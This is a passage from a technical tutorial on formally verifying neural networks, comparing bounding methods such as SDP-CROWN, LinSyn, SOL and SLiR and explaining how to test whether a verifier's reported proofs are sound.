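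The Transformer result is weaker evidence about general nonlinearities than it seems, because these Transformers also contain ReLUs, and splitting only the ReLUs already verified 70 of the 92 images. The same holds to a lesser degree for 23 properties of a network that plans the output of power plants. An attack disproved one. Of the other 22, the verifier proved 16 without splitting, 21 with ReLU splits chosen by the new score, and all 22 with GenBaB.

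Splitting helps least when the first bounds are very loose. On two of the eight MNIST networks that Shi and colleagues tested, GenBaB verified no more images than slope optimisation alone. They suspect this is because the networks weren't trained for robustness.

These networks are small and the results date from 2024. Much of the work on splitting since then has still concerned ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) says splitting is typically used for piecewise-linear activations, though it notes that others have used it successfully on general ones. For control systems, *Closing the Loop* bounds a function of several variables as a whole, using values on a grid, and searches over splits of that grid and of the controller's neurons together. Its bounds are sound for any choice of slopes, so gradient steps can also tighten them.

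### The limit of relaxing neurons one at a time

The true maximum of y = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2) is 2, but slope optimisation can't improve the upper bound of 3 because the upper lines have no free slope. As the PRIMA example showed, no other sound line for a single ReLU would help either.

The same limit applies to every module that takes one interval and returns lines for one neuron, whatever the activation. Such a module can be improved only until each pair of lines is the best possible for its interval. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 result by Salman and colleagues that CROWN's family of ReLU lines has essentially reached this limit for box-shaped regions.

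Splitting gets around the limit by changing the intervals. The alternative is to bound several neurons together, as PRIMA does in ERAN.

### SDP-CROWN for Euclidean balls

Relaxing neurons separately loses even more precision when the input region is a Euclidean ball. The module's bounding lines have to be valid on the whole box around the ball, including the corners, which in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

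Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) on the disk of radius 1. Each input lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU's upper line is 0.5v + 0.5, and the linear lower bound is

−0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 1

Since ReLU(v) = (v + |v|)/2, the constant only has to offset the largest value of (|x1| + |x2|)/2. That value is 1 on the square, at its corners, but only about 0.707 on the disk, so the constant can change from −1 to −0.707. The smallest value of the linear bound on the disk then rises from −1.707 to −1.414, which is exact. With n neurons, the constant shrinks by a factor of √n.

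SDP-CROWN generalises this step. It takes the slopes g from ordinary bound propagation and computes a new constant. For a layer of ReLUs with output coefficients c, on a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ, the constant is

h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ)
φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0)

Any λ > 0 gives a sound bound, so gradient steps can adjust λ along with the slopes. In the example, φ is (−0.5, −0.5), and the best λ is 0.707, which gives h = −0.707. The formula comes from semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that can describe how neurons depend on each other. For a layer of n neurons, the usual semidefinite methods need about n² parameters, while SDP-CROWN adds one.

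Chiu and colleagues measured verified accuracy, the share of the first 200 test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. The last column gives the share that survived an attack, which is an upper bound on verified accuracy for any sound verifier. Times are averages per image on one V100 GPU.

| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
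| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 54% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 0% (17 s) | 16% (257 s) | 81.5% (12 s) | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 35.5% (63 s) | 42.5% (10 s) | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 63.5% (73 s) | 72.5% |

On the last network, which has about 65,000 neurons, neither better slopes nor splitting came close to SDP-CROWN. On the fully connected network, β-CROWN certified slightly more than SDP-CROWN but needed over a hundred times as much computation.

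The advantage is probably larger on these networks than it would be elsewhere, because Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them so that their outputs change slowly with the input. Even a very simple method does well on such networks. It limits how far the scores can move by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. On the large convolutional network, this method certified 47.5% of the images, and computing the limit took about a second in total. It is worth trying first for any Euclidean ball.

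Unlike the usual module, a module for SDP-CROWN has to bound a whole layer at once, and it needs the ball's centre and radius as well as the intervals. The formula above also applies only to ReLU, so a new activation would need its own derivation.

### What to try first

A sensible order for a box-shaped region is:

| Step | Needs from the module | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Optimise slopes for the last layer | adjustable, differentiable lines | one bounding pass and one gradient computation per step |
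| 2. Optimise the hidden bounds as well | the same | more time and memory per step |
| 3. Improve the lines of a custom activation | a rule that is tight on both wide and narrow intervals | programming time, little extra running time |
| 4. Split the inputs, if there are only a few | lines that approach the curve on narrow intervals | up to twice as many boxes per round |
| 5. Split at neurons | the same, and a cutting point for smooth activations | often minutes per property |
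| 6. Bound neurons jointly | a rule for a group of neurons | PRIMA averaged 159 seconds per image on a small network |

For ReLU networks on Euclidean balls, SDP-CROWN should come right after step 1. In tests by Chiu and colleagues, it took 0.7 to 3.2 times as long as α-CROWN, while β-CROWN's splitting took far longer and usually certified less.

Step 3 should come before any splitting, because a loose module makes every subproblem harder. Running step 4 or 5 for about a minute before a long run shows whether the worst lower bound is moving towards zero. If the bound hardly moves, more time is unlikely to help, and trying a joint relaxation or proving the property on a smaller region makes more sense.

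## Using a module that derives the bounds automatically

Improving a custom activation's bounding lines by hand takes programming time and some knowledge of the curve. Four methods automate this work and need little more than the activation's formula. All four have run inside auto_LiRPA in place of its own bounding modules.

The methods differ mainly in when they do their slowest computation. LinSyn and SOL derive new lines during the run, for every interval they receive. The example-guided method prepares lines for a wide range of intervals before the user loads a network. SLiR does its slow step once per layer and can then try many slopes with little extra computation.

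### LinSyn: guess a line, then prove it

Paulsen and Wang tried to find the tightest sound line in a single optimisation, but this was very slow. LinSyn therefore first finds a line that is tight and almost sound, then shifts it until it can prove the line sound.

Their example is the upper line for the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5]. LinSyn samples the curve at evenly spaced points, here −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. It then finds the line c₁x + c₂ that has the smallest area under it and isn't below the curve at any sample. This is a linear program:

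minimise 5.625c₁ + 4.5c₂, subject to
−c₁ + c₂ ≥ 0.269
0.25c₁ + c₂ ≥ 0.562
1.5c₁ + c₂ ≥ 0.818
2.75c₁ + c₂ ≥ 0.940

The solution is about 0.204x + 0.511, the line through the two middle samples. (The paper has 6.625 instead of 5.625 and gives the solution as 0.104x + 0.649. That line is below the curve at 1.5 and 2.75, so it breaks two of the constraints.)

The curve rises above the line between the two middle samples, by as much as 0.016 near x = 0.91. LinSyn estimates this violation with L-BFGS-B, a local optimiser that starts from the worst of a set of sampled points and follows the derivative. Because a local optimiser can miss the true maximum, LinSyn adds a margin of about a millionth to the estimate. It then shifts the line up by the total and passes it to dReal, a solver for formulas with nonlinear functions.

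dReal searches for a point where the line is still too low. It uses interval arithmetic to bound the difference between line and curve over the whole interval. If the bound doesn't settle the question, it cuts the interval into pieces and bounds each of them. The line is sound once dReal has ruled out every piece. If dReal fails, LinSyn raises the line by another millionth and calls it again.

In the example, the final line is about 0.204x + 0.528. At the midpoint of the interval, its height is 0.783. The best possible line, the tangent at the midpoint, has a height of 0.777 there, so four samples were enough to come within 0.006 of it.

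LinSyn usually computes a pair of lines in less than a hundredth of a second, but every neuron needs its own pair. On the MNIST swish network with 2,608 neurons, this took about eight seconds per image. LinSyn also handles functions with several inputs, such as the products in an LSTM, by fitting planes instead of lines. It solves the linear programs with Gurobi. If the activation contains an operation that dReal doesn't support, the user has to supply interval bounds for that operation.

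### SOL: sample only where the line touches

Biktairov and Deshmukh (2023), in *SOL*, replace the solver with a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on the curve's steepness. For the sigmoid, L is 1/4. If the line is well above the curve at one point, L limits how quickly that gap can close nearby, so a single sample can prove the line sound on a small cell around that point.

For an upper line, SOL works as follows:

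1. Cut the interval into a few equal cells and sample the curve at the centre of each.
2. Find the tightest line over these samples.
3. For each cell, compute the gap between line and curve that the centre needs for the line to be sound on the whole cell.
4. Halve every cell whose gap falls short by more than a set tolerance, and return to step 2.
5. When no such cell is left, raise the line by the tolerance.

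The samples can only make the line too low, so the area under it before the final shift is never larger than the optimal area. The shift adds a known amount, so SOL can guarantee that its final area is within a chosen ε of the optimal area. LinSyn cannot guarantee this.

Step 3 uses two conditions and takes whichever needs the smaller gap. The line's own slope a is at most L too, so on a cell that extends δ to each side of its centre, a gap of 2Lδ is always enough. The second condition also uses L₂, a limit on how fast the slope can change:

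|f′(centre) − a|·δ + ½L₂δ²

For a sigmoid cell with δ = 0.1, the first condition requires a gap of 0.05. Where the line touches the curve, their slopes are equal, and since L₂ is about 0.096, the second condition requires a gap of only 0.0005. Small cells are therefore necessary only around the points of contact.

For activations with one input, SOL solves step 2 by bisecting on the line's height at the midpoint. With LinSyn's four samples, suppose we guess a height of 0.77 at x = 1.25. The samples to the left limit the slope to at most 0.208, and those to the right require at least 0.190, so a line of this height exists. At a height of 0.76, the slope would have to be at most 0.198 and at least 0.230, which is impossible, so the best height is between 0.76 and 0.77. In tests on 500-point problems, bisection was faster than Gurobi and SciPy.

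On randomly chosen intervals between −3 and 3, with ε = 10⁻⁵, SOL's lines were ten times closer to the optimum than LinSyn's and took a third of the time to compute. The tighter lines improved the final proofs much less. On the six convolutional networks from LinSyn's tests with swish, GELU and Log-Log, SOL certified at most 2 percentage points more of the images than LinSyn, though it was about four times as fast at its loosest setting. Tightening ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ changed the width of the output bounds by less than 1%.

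So once a module bounds the activation as a whole, shrinking the area further hardly helps. Any further gain from lines for single neurons has to come from choosing lines that tighten the output bounds, as slope optimisation does. LinSyn and SOL don't support this, because each returns one line and would have to start again for every new slope.

### The example-guided method: prove everything in advance

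Paulsen and Wang's *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations* (2022) does the main derivation before the verifier runs. It produces a function that takes any l and u between −10 and 10 and immediately returns sound linear bounds.

The preparation divides the possible values of l and u into steps of 0.25. This gives 6,400 boxes, about half of which contain valid intervals with l < u. One box might hold all intervals that start between −1.5 and −1.25 and end between 5.25 and 5.5. Each box gets one of two templates for the upper line (the lower line works the same way on the negated function):

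- the secant through the curve's end points, plus a constant shift
- the tangent at a point t that depends on l and u, plus a constant shift

If the secant is a valid upper bound for more than half of the sampled intervals in a box, the program uses the secant for that box. Otherwise it learns to predict the tangent point t. It generates examples by solving LinSyn's linear program for many intervals in the box and finding the tangent closest to each solution. It then fits a linear regression and a small ReLU network to the examples and keeps whichever has the smaller error. Predicting t is easier than predicting the line's slope and constant directly because t, unlike the slope, changes almost linearly with l and u in most places.

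A learned function isn't guaranteed to give sound bounds, so the last step computes the shift. For each box, an interval-based solver called IbexOpt bounds how far the curve can rise above the template's line over all l, u and x in the box. Adding this amount to the constant makes the template sound for every interval in the box. A badly learned t can make the lines looser, but not unsound.

During verification, the module rounds l down and u up to multiples of 0.25 and looks up the box. The lookup takes the same short time for every activation, but the preparation took 6.3 hours of processor time for swish and 17.7 for LiSHT (x·tanh(x)), almost all of it in IbexOpt. The waiting time was about an eighth of that on the eight-core test machine. The results of the preparation work for any network with the same activation.

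On the MNIST swish network, the method certified 74% of the images in 195 seconds. LinSyn had certified 76% in 796 seconds on a similar computer.

The method is useful only for intervals within the prepared range of −10 to 10. For other intervals, the module falls back to dReal's interval bounds, which give horizontal lines. The proof covers only intervals at least 0.01 wide, so anyone who reuses the method should widen narrower ones first. This is sound because lines that are valid on an interval are valid on every part of it.

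### SLiR: pick the slope, compute the constant

For hand-written modules, the earlier advice for functions that change curvature was to choose a slope first and then find the constant. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, turn this into a general method, SLiR. For a slope m, the upper line is mx + b with

b = max of f(x) − mx over [l, u]

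and the lower line uses the minimum. Every slope gives a sound line, so gradient steps can change m freely as long as the program can recompute b quickly.

For some functions it can do so exactly, because a formula gives the points where f′(x) = m, and the program only has to compare the values there and at l and u. For the sigmoid, the formula is

x = ln(s/(1 − s)), with s = ½ ± √(¼ − m)

On [−1, 3.5] with m = 0.2, this gives x = ±0.962. The values of f(x) − mx at −1, −0.962, 0.962 and 3.5 are 0.469, 0.469, 0.531 and 0.271. The upper line with this slope is therefore about 0.2x + 0.531, and the lower line is about 0.2x + 0.271.

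Kern and colleagues also give formulas for tanh, ELU, exponentials, square roots, sine, hard swish and any function made of straight pieces. The tanh formula in their main text has a misprint. It gives the points as arctan(±√(1 − m)), but the function should be artanh, the inverse of tanh, as in their appendix. On [−2, 2] with m = 0.5, the correct constant for the upper line is 0.266. The misprinted formula gives 0.240, which makes the line cut through the curve.

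The exact method fits easily into the softplus module written earlier. The example below uses softsign, x/(1 + |x|), whose slope, 1/(1 + |x|)², equals m at x = ±(1/√m − 1).

```python
def shift(f, m, points, l, u):
    pts = [l, u] + [torch.minimum(torch.maximum(p, l), u) for p in points]
    vals = torch.stack([f(p) - m * p for p in pts])
    return vals.min(0).values, vals.max(0).values

class BoundMySoftsign(BoundMySoftplus):
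    def forward(self, x):
        return F.softsign(x)

    def interval_propagate(self, *v):
        return F.softsign(v[0][0]), F.softsign(v[0][1])   # increasing

    def relax(self, l, u):
        m = (F.softsign(u) - F.softsign(l)) / (u - l).clamp(min=1e-6)
        p = 1 / m.clamp(min=1e-12).sqrt() - 1
        c_lo, c_up = shift(F.softsign, m, [p, -p], l, u)
        return m, c_lo, m, c_up
```

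On [−2, 2] this returns the bounds x/3 − 0.179 and x/3 + 0.179. The code moves points outside [l, u] to the nearest endpoint, which it checks anyway, so they don't affect the bounds. Both lines use the secant's slope. Giving each line its own adjustable slope would make the module suitable for slope optimisation. As before, the activation also needs its own `Function` and node name.

Kern and colleagues report that the relaxations for the one-input activations that SLiR and α-CROWN both support take 154 lines of code in SLiR and 1,340 in α-CROWN.

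### When no formula exists

For swish, GELU and Mish, no simple formula gives the points where f′(x) = m. A program could bound the maximum of f(x) − mx with a solver, as LinSyn does, but it would have to do so for every neuron at every gradient step. SLiR instead encloses the curve between two chains of straight segments, called envelopes, and uses these in place of the curve. It builds them once for each layer, before the gradient steps begin, over a range that covers the pre-activation bounds of all the layer's neurons:

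1. Join points on the curve by straight segments, making each as long as possible while its error stays near 0.0001.
2. For each segment, compute a guaranteed limit on how far the curve rises above it, and raise the segment by this amount. Lower a second copy in the same way.
3. For a given slope m, find the largest value of the upper envelope minus mx. On each segment this is at one of the two ends, so the program only compares end points.

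The first step uses ordinary numerical routines, whose results can be slightly wrong. These errors are harmless because the second step makes the envelope sound regardless of what the first step produced. Neighbouring segments may not meet after the shifts, which is also harmless.

The second step uses a method that Piyavskii published in 1972. If the function is never steeper than L, its values at two points limit how high it can get between them, because it can rise from the left point and fall to the right point with a steepness of at most L. These two limits form a peak. The program evaluates the function at the point below the highest peak, which replaces that peak with two lower ones. The program repeats this until the highest peak is within 0.0001 of the function or it has taken 1,000 steps.

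SLiR refines this in two ways. It can use a different L on different parts of the curve, and it applies L to the activation itself instead of to f(x) − γx, where γ is the segment's slope. For example, swish on [0, 1] is never steeper than 1.1, and the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0.731) has slope 0.731. The standard method adds these to get a slope limit of 1.831, so its first peak is 0.92 above the segment. Applying the 1.1 limit to swish and then subtracting the segment lowers that peak to 0.31. The true maximum is 0 because swish is convex on this interval.

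The user has to provide L. If L is too small, the envelope can be unsound without any error message. An L that is too large only makes the second step slower or the envelope looser.

### Which slopes are worth trying

Every slope can give a sound bound, but most of these bounds are too loose to be useful. For the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], a slope of 0.3 gives the upper line 0.3x + 0.569, which meets the curve only at the left end. The line through the same point with slope 0.236 is also sound, and it is lower everywhere else on the interval. At x = 3.5 it reaches 1.33, while the first line reaches 1.62.

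The useful slopes are those of the curve's upper convex hull, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below the curve. In this example, the hull starts with a straight piece of slope 0.236 and then follows the sigmoid, whose slope falls to 0.028 at the right end. Kern and colleagues prove that for any upper line with a slope outside the hull's range, there is a lower upper line with a slope inside that range. The corresponding result holds for lower lines and the lower hull.

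SLiR therefore writes each slope as

m = m_min + (m_max − m_min)·sigmoid(θ)

and applies the gradient steps to θ, so m always stays in the range. It computes the hull from sampled points and repeats this at every step, because the intervals [l, u] get narrower as the bounds improve. An inexact hull doesn't affect soundness. (The paper's formula for turning a starting slope back into θ is missing a term. If p is the slope's relative position in the range, θ should be ln(p/(1 − p)), not ln p. The mistake would only change where the search starts.)

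Restricting the slope makes a clear difference. When Kern and colleagues allowed every slope that the curve has in the interval, the number of certified images fell from 86 to 79 on a LiSHT network and from 32 to 25 on a Log-Log network. When they kept the range but applied the gradient steps directly to m, the number for the Log-Log network fell to 24. The refinements to Piyavskii's method mattered less. Without either of them, no network lost more than two certified images.

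### SLiR's comparison with the other methods

Kern and colleagues built SLiR into auto_LiRPA and tested it on LinSyn's Log-Log networks and the small convolutional networks from the example-guided paper. They used the same 100 images per network and the same pixel changes as the earlier papers. Each run used four processor cores. The table gives the number of certified images, with the total time in seconds in brackets. "First lines" refers to results before slope optimisation, and "optimised" to results after 20 gradient steps for each side of the output bounds.

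| Method | Design | MNIST GELU | MNIST LiSHT | MNIST Mish | MNIST swish | CIFAR-10 LiSHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinSyn | solver proof for each interval | 72 (1,345) | – | – | 76 (1,338) | – |
| SOL | adaptive samples for each interval | 73 | – | – | 76 | – |
| Example-guided | prepared lines, looked up | 70 (183) | 11 (114) | 28 (140) | 74 (115) | 0 (185) |
| α-CROWN, first lines | hand-written lines for GELU, otherwise decomposition | 64 (7) | 0 (9) | 0 (45) | 34 (10) | 0 (15) |
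| α-CROWN, optimised | the same | 70 (3,488) | 9 (3,625) | 6 (16,172) | 47 (3,959) | 0 (17,899) |
| SLiR, first lines | chosen slope, computed constant | 72 (647) | 81 (950) | 63 (857) | 76 (567) | 0 (953) |
| SLiR, optimised | the same | 75 (5,794) | 86 (6,940) | 66 (6,213) | 76 (5,860) | 0 (21,328) |
| No counterexample found | attack only | 92 | 95 | 92 | 86 | 56 |

The largest differences are for LiSHT and Mish, which α-CROWN has to decompose. Decomposition also slows α-CROWN down on the Mish network, where SLiR's optimised run took less than half as long and certified eleven times as many images. The "up to 7.8×" in the paper's abstract matches the LiSHT column, where SLiR certified 86 images and the best other method certified 11.

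For GELU, which has a dedicated relaxation in α-CROWN, the gap is only 75 to 70, and SLiR took longer. In Paulsen and Wang's 2022 test on the same GELU network, decomposition certified 1% of the images, while α-CROWN's first lines now certify 64 images in seven seconds. α-CROWN still has no dedicated relaxation for Swish, and its first lines for Swish certify about as many images as in 2022.

Most of SLiR's advantage comes from its initial lines, before optimisation. Optimisation added three images for GELU, five for LiSHT, three for Mish and none for swish, and took about seven to ten times as long in total. It helped most on the MNIST Log-Log network, which isn't in the table, raising the count from 23 to 32. (α-CROWN produced NaN on both Log-Log networks.) A user with limited time should therefore run SLiR without optimisation first, then optimise only the undecided properties.

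On CIFAR-10, the methods that treat the activation as a whole performed almost equally. For GELU, SLiR certified 21 images after optimisation, while LinSyn and SOL each certified 20. No method certified any images on the CIFAR-10 LiSHT network, although the attack failed on 56. Since the area between SLiR's lines starts close to the minimum and 20 gradient steps didn't help, bounding each neuron separately may not be enough for this network. The next step would be to try splitting or joint constraints.

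Kern and colleagues suggest a reason for the example-guided method's low counts on LiSHT and Mish. In one of their Mish examples, a single template covers all intervals that start between −9 and −8 and end between −1 and 0, so its shift has to be large enough for the worst of them. These boxes of start and end points are one unit wide, four times the width reported for the experiments in the method's paper, so a finer division might do better. Intervals that extend beyond −10 or 10 probably prevent more images from being verified.

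Kern and colleagues also tested the exact version of SLiR on larger MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons. After optimisation, SLiR and α-CROWN both certified 33 images on the sigmoid network. On the tanh network, SLiR certified 21 and α-CROWN certified 20. SLiR took about 1.5 times as long as α-CROWN. It also certified 64 images on an ELU network, which α-CROWN couldn't process. With envelopes instead of the exact version, SLiR certified slightly fewer images on the sigmoid network and took more than twice as long on the tanh network, so the exact formula is worth deriving where one exists.

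### How far to trust the numbers

SLiR's developers ran this comparison, and the networks in the table have at most 5,376 neurons. They copied SOL's results from its paper and had to replace a library to run LinSyn, which may have changed LinSyn's times. A gap like 86 to 11 is too large to depend on such details, but the differences of one to five images for GELU and swish could easily change on other networks.

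The evidence for the older methods is better because other researchers have rerun them. Biktairov and Deshmukh reran LinSyn and got fractions within 0.01 of those Paulsen and Wang had published for all six convolutional networks. Kern and colleagues reran the example-guided method on MNIST and reproduced its published results exactly, from 0.74 for swish to 0.11 for LiSHT.

### Choosing a method

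If an activation has a formula for the points where f′(x) = m, the short exact module above is the easiest option and needs no extra software. For functions without one, such as Mish and LiSHT, SLiR's envelopes gave the best results. Kern and colleagues have published their code and test data.

LinSyn is still useful for operators with several inputs, which SLiR doesn't cover. SOL's theory also covers them, but its tests used only functions of one input. Kern and colleagues report times only for tools whose source code they could get, and they report none for SOL, so its code may be hard to obtain.

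The example-guided method can save time for someone who verifies many networks with the same activation. For swish, the preparation takes about 47 minutes on eight cores. Each batch of 100 MNIST images then takes 115 seconds, compared with 567 for SLiR's first lines, so the time saved would exceed the preparation time after about seven batches. The method certifies almost as many images as SLiR's first lines do. Its code is available in *Artifact* (2022), a 1.8 GB archive with instructions for reproducing the published results.

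## Testing whether a reported proof is sound

The soundness theorem for bound propagation assumes that the verifier's code for each bounding module is correct, whether that code was written by hand or generated. It also assumes exact arithmetic and a graph that matches the user's network. If any of these assumptions is false, the program can still print "verified".

### How false proofs arise

The simplest cause of an unsound proof is a wrong formula in a bounding module. Suppose a programmer halves the constant in ReLU's upper line, so that over [−2, 2] the module returns 0.5v + 0.5 instead of 0.5v + 1. At v = 2 this line gives 1.5, but ReLU(2) is 2. In the two-input network, a verifier using this module would wrongly conclude that ReLU(h1) never exceeds 1.5, although it reaches 2 at x1 = x2 = 1. For y = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2), the same module gives y ≤ x1 + 1 and therefore y ≤ 2, which is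 the exact maximum. A correct bound on one network is thus weak evidence that a module is correct. Anyone who finds such an error has to rerun every proof that used the module, including those whose conclusions are true.

Rounding can also make a reported proof unsound. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. A final bound is often the sum of thousands of rounded products, so a computed lower bound may be just above zero when the exact one is just below it.

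Exporting a network can also change it. Many exporters run the model once on a sample input and record the operations. If the model's code contains an `if`, the exported file has only the branch that the sample input took. Exporting a model in training mode is another source of error, because batch normalisation then uses the current batch's statistics instead of the stored ones. Comparing the original and exported networks on random inputs catches a missing branch only if some of the inputs take that branch in the original.

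Finally, branch and bound can hide the earlier problem of a NaN bound being counted as a proof. If the loop keeps only boxes with `lb <= 0`, it discards any box whose bound is NaN, and the remaining boxes may finish normally.

### Sampling one module

The most direct test compares a module's bounding lines with the activation function's curve on many intervals. The function below draws 2,000 intervals, from a millionth of a unit to 100 units wide, and checks 1,001 points in each.

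```python
def audit(f, relax, n=2000, k=1001, tol=1e-12):
    d = torch.float64
    c = torch.empty(n, dtype=d).uniform_(-50, 50)        # centres
    w = 10 ** torch.empty(n, dtype=d).uniform_(-6, 2)    # widths
    l, u = c - w / 2, c + w / 2
    s_lo, c_lo, s_up, c_up = relax(l, u)
    v = l + torch.linspace(0, 1, k, dtype=d)[:, None] * (u - l)
    y = f(v)
    gap = torch.maximum(s_lo * v + c_lo - y,             # lower line too high
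                        y - s_up * v - c_up).amax(0)     # upper line too low
    bad = ~(gap <= tol)                                  # also catches NaN
    return l[bad], u[bad], gap[bad]

l, u, gap = audit(F.softplus,
                  lambda l, u: BoundMySoftplus.relax(None, l, u))
```

For the softplus module, this should return a few intervals around 20, with violations of up to 2 × 10⁻⁹. PyTorch's `F.softplus` returns x once x exceeds 20, so its curve drops by e⁻²⁰ at that point and isn't quite convex. In 32-bit arithmetic, the drop is much smaller than the rounding error. In 64-bit arithmetic, lowering one constant by 10⁻⁸ and raising the other by the same amount removes the violation.

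The sampled points must include both ends of the interval. The faulty ReLU line from above is valid for v between −1 and 1, so on [−2, 2] only points outside that range reveal the error. A second run in 32-bit arithmetic, with a looser tolerance and intervals that reach into the thousands, checks for overflow.

A clear violation proves that the module is unsound, but a clean run doesn't prove that it is sound, because the curve could cross a line between two samples. On an interval 7 units wide, the samples are 0.007 apart, so every point is within 0.0035 of a sample. Softplus and its lines have slopes between 0 and 1, so the vertical distance between curve and line changes by at most 0.0035 from a sample to any point nearest to it. (LinSyn avoids this uncertainty by having dReal check the whole interval.) The test doesn't check intervals that it didn't draw. It also doesn't check the sign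 rule in `bound_backward`, which the earlier softplus network with a negative weight covers.

### Comparing whole networks with known answers

For a small ReLU network, a mixed-integer program can compute the exact maximum of an output, up to the solver's tolerances. Every sound upper bound must be at least that high. Testing each hidden neuron as well as the final output helps because errors can cancel, as in the halved-constant example.

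A simpler check is to run the network on random inputs and look for outputs outside the computed bounds. ACT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, has this check built in, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The check is weak when the network has many input variables. If an output is the sum of 784 pixel changes, each between −1 and 1, its true maximum is 784. A million random images would rarely give a sum above about 80, so the check would probably miss a false upper bound of 100.

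An attack gets closer to the extremes, and its result can be used to test the verifier even if it finds no counterexample. If x* is the point where the attack found the smallest margin F(x*), the verifier's lower bound on F over a small box around x* must not exceed F(x*). The bounds are nearly exact on a small box, so even a small error can show up, but this tests the modules only on narrow intervals.

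The competition also has a benchmark set with known verdicts, called SAT ReLU. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and encoded each as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The property has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that claims a proof for one of the 50 satisfiable formulas has a bug, and so does one that reports a counterexample for any of the other 50. The networks contain only affine layers and ReLUs, so they can't test a module for any other activation.

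### Planted counterexamples

Ordinary benchmarks can't settle whether a verifier's reported proof is correct when no other tool can confirm or refute it. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a set of vision Transformers, and no participant found a counterexample to any. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) cite this case in *SoundnessBench* as a reason for building a benchmark with counterexamples known in advance.

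They trained 26 small networks on random data, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. Training pushed each network to misclassify ten chosen points and to withstand attacks everywhere else. Of these 260 points, they kept the 206 that two strong attacks failed to find. One of the attacks used 1,000 random starts with 5,000 steps each. They then mixed in 260 ordinary properties without planted counterexamples, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

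A claimed proof for any of the 206 reveals a bug. The counts below follow from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Verifier | False proofs | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting at neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting at neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | average pooling |
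| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | tanh, vision Transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | – |

The last two tools don't support the vision Transformers. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to one module in auto_LiRPA, which both tools use. Average pooling moves a window across an image in steps. The module assumed that each step was as long as the window, and when it wasn't, the module returned false bounds without a warning. The developers have since fixed this, but anyone with an older proof for a network with overlapping pooling windows should rerun it. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though Marabou's developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver.

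An unsound verifier can still pass SoundnessBench. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and all hidden intervals by a fixed share. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only after the intervals had shrunk by 26% to 50%. When they instead made the tools skip subproblems in branch and bound, they had to drop 38% to 45% of the new subproblems in each round to get a false proof. Every input in a planted counterexample is at least 98% of the allowed distance from its original value, so shrinking the region by 3% already excludes the counterexample. Loose bounds are probably why the tools still proved nothing at that point. Loose bounds elsewhere in a network can therefore hide an unsound module, which is a good reason to test each module separately.

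*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that every property in the competition's smaller version of the benchmark has a counterexample, so a reported proof probably means a bug. A tool that always answers "unknown" would pass, so the test is useful only alongside properties that the tool can prove.

### Running a second verifier

Two verifiers disagree when one reports a proof and the other reports a counterexample; an answer of "unknown" doesn't count. The user can find out which verifier is wrong by running the network on the counterexample. If the counterexample violates the property, the proof is false; otherwise, the verifier that reported the counterexample is faulty. *DelBugV* (2023), which describes a tool for shrinking a network while preserving the verifier error it triggers, uses this check.

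Agreement between two verifiers is stronger evidence that a proof is sound if they share little code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs for average pooling because they used the same bounding module, auto_LiRPA. PyRAT, Luna or ERAN is therefore a better check on an auto_LiRPA result than another tool built on auto_LiRPA.

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly inside the region. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. A user can likewise leave such cases undecided.

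The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The 2026 report counts wrong results together with missing counterexamples, so its numbers are upper limits on false proofs. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 properties and had one such result. PyRAT had none, nnenum had 58, and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, but most of these were probably missing counterexamples. On one set of 62 properties, it proved none of the 45 true ones and received 17 penalties, the same as the number of false ones.

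### Rounding errors and higher precision

Early verifiers often ignored rounding. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) lists Reluplex, Planet and Sherlock as unsound because they relied on floating-point linear programming solvers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims on a pretrained network, and built networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

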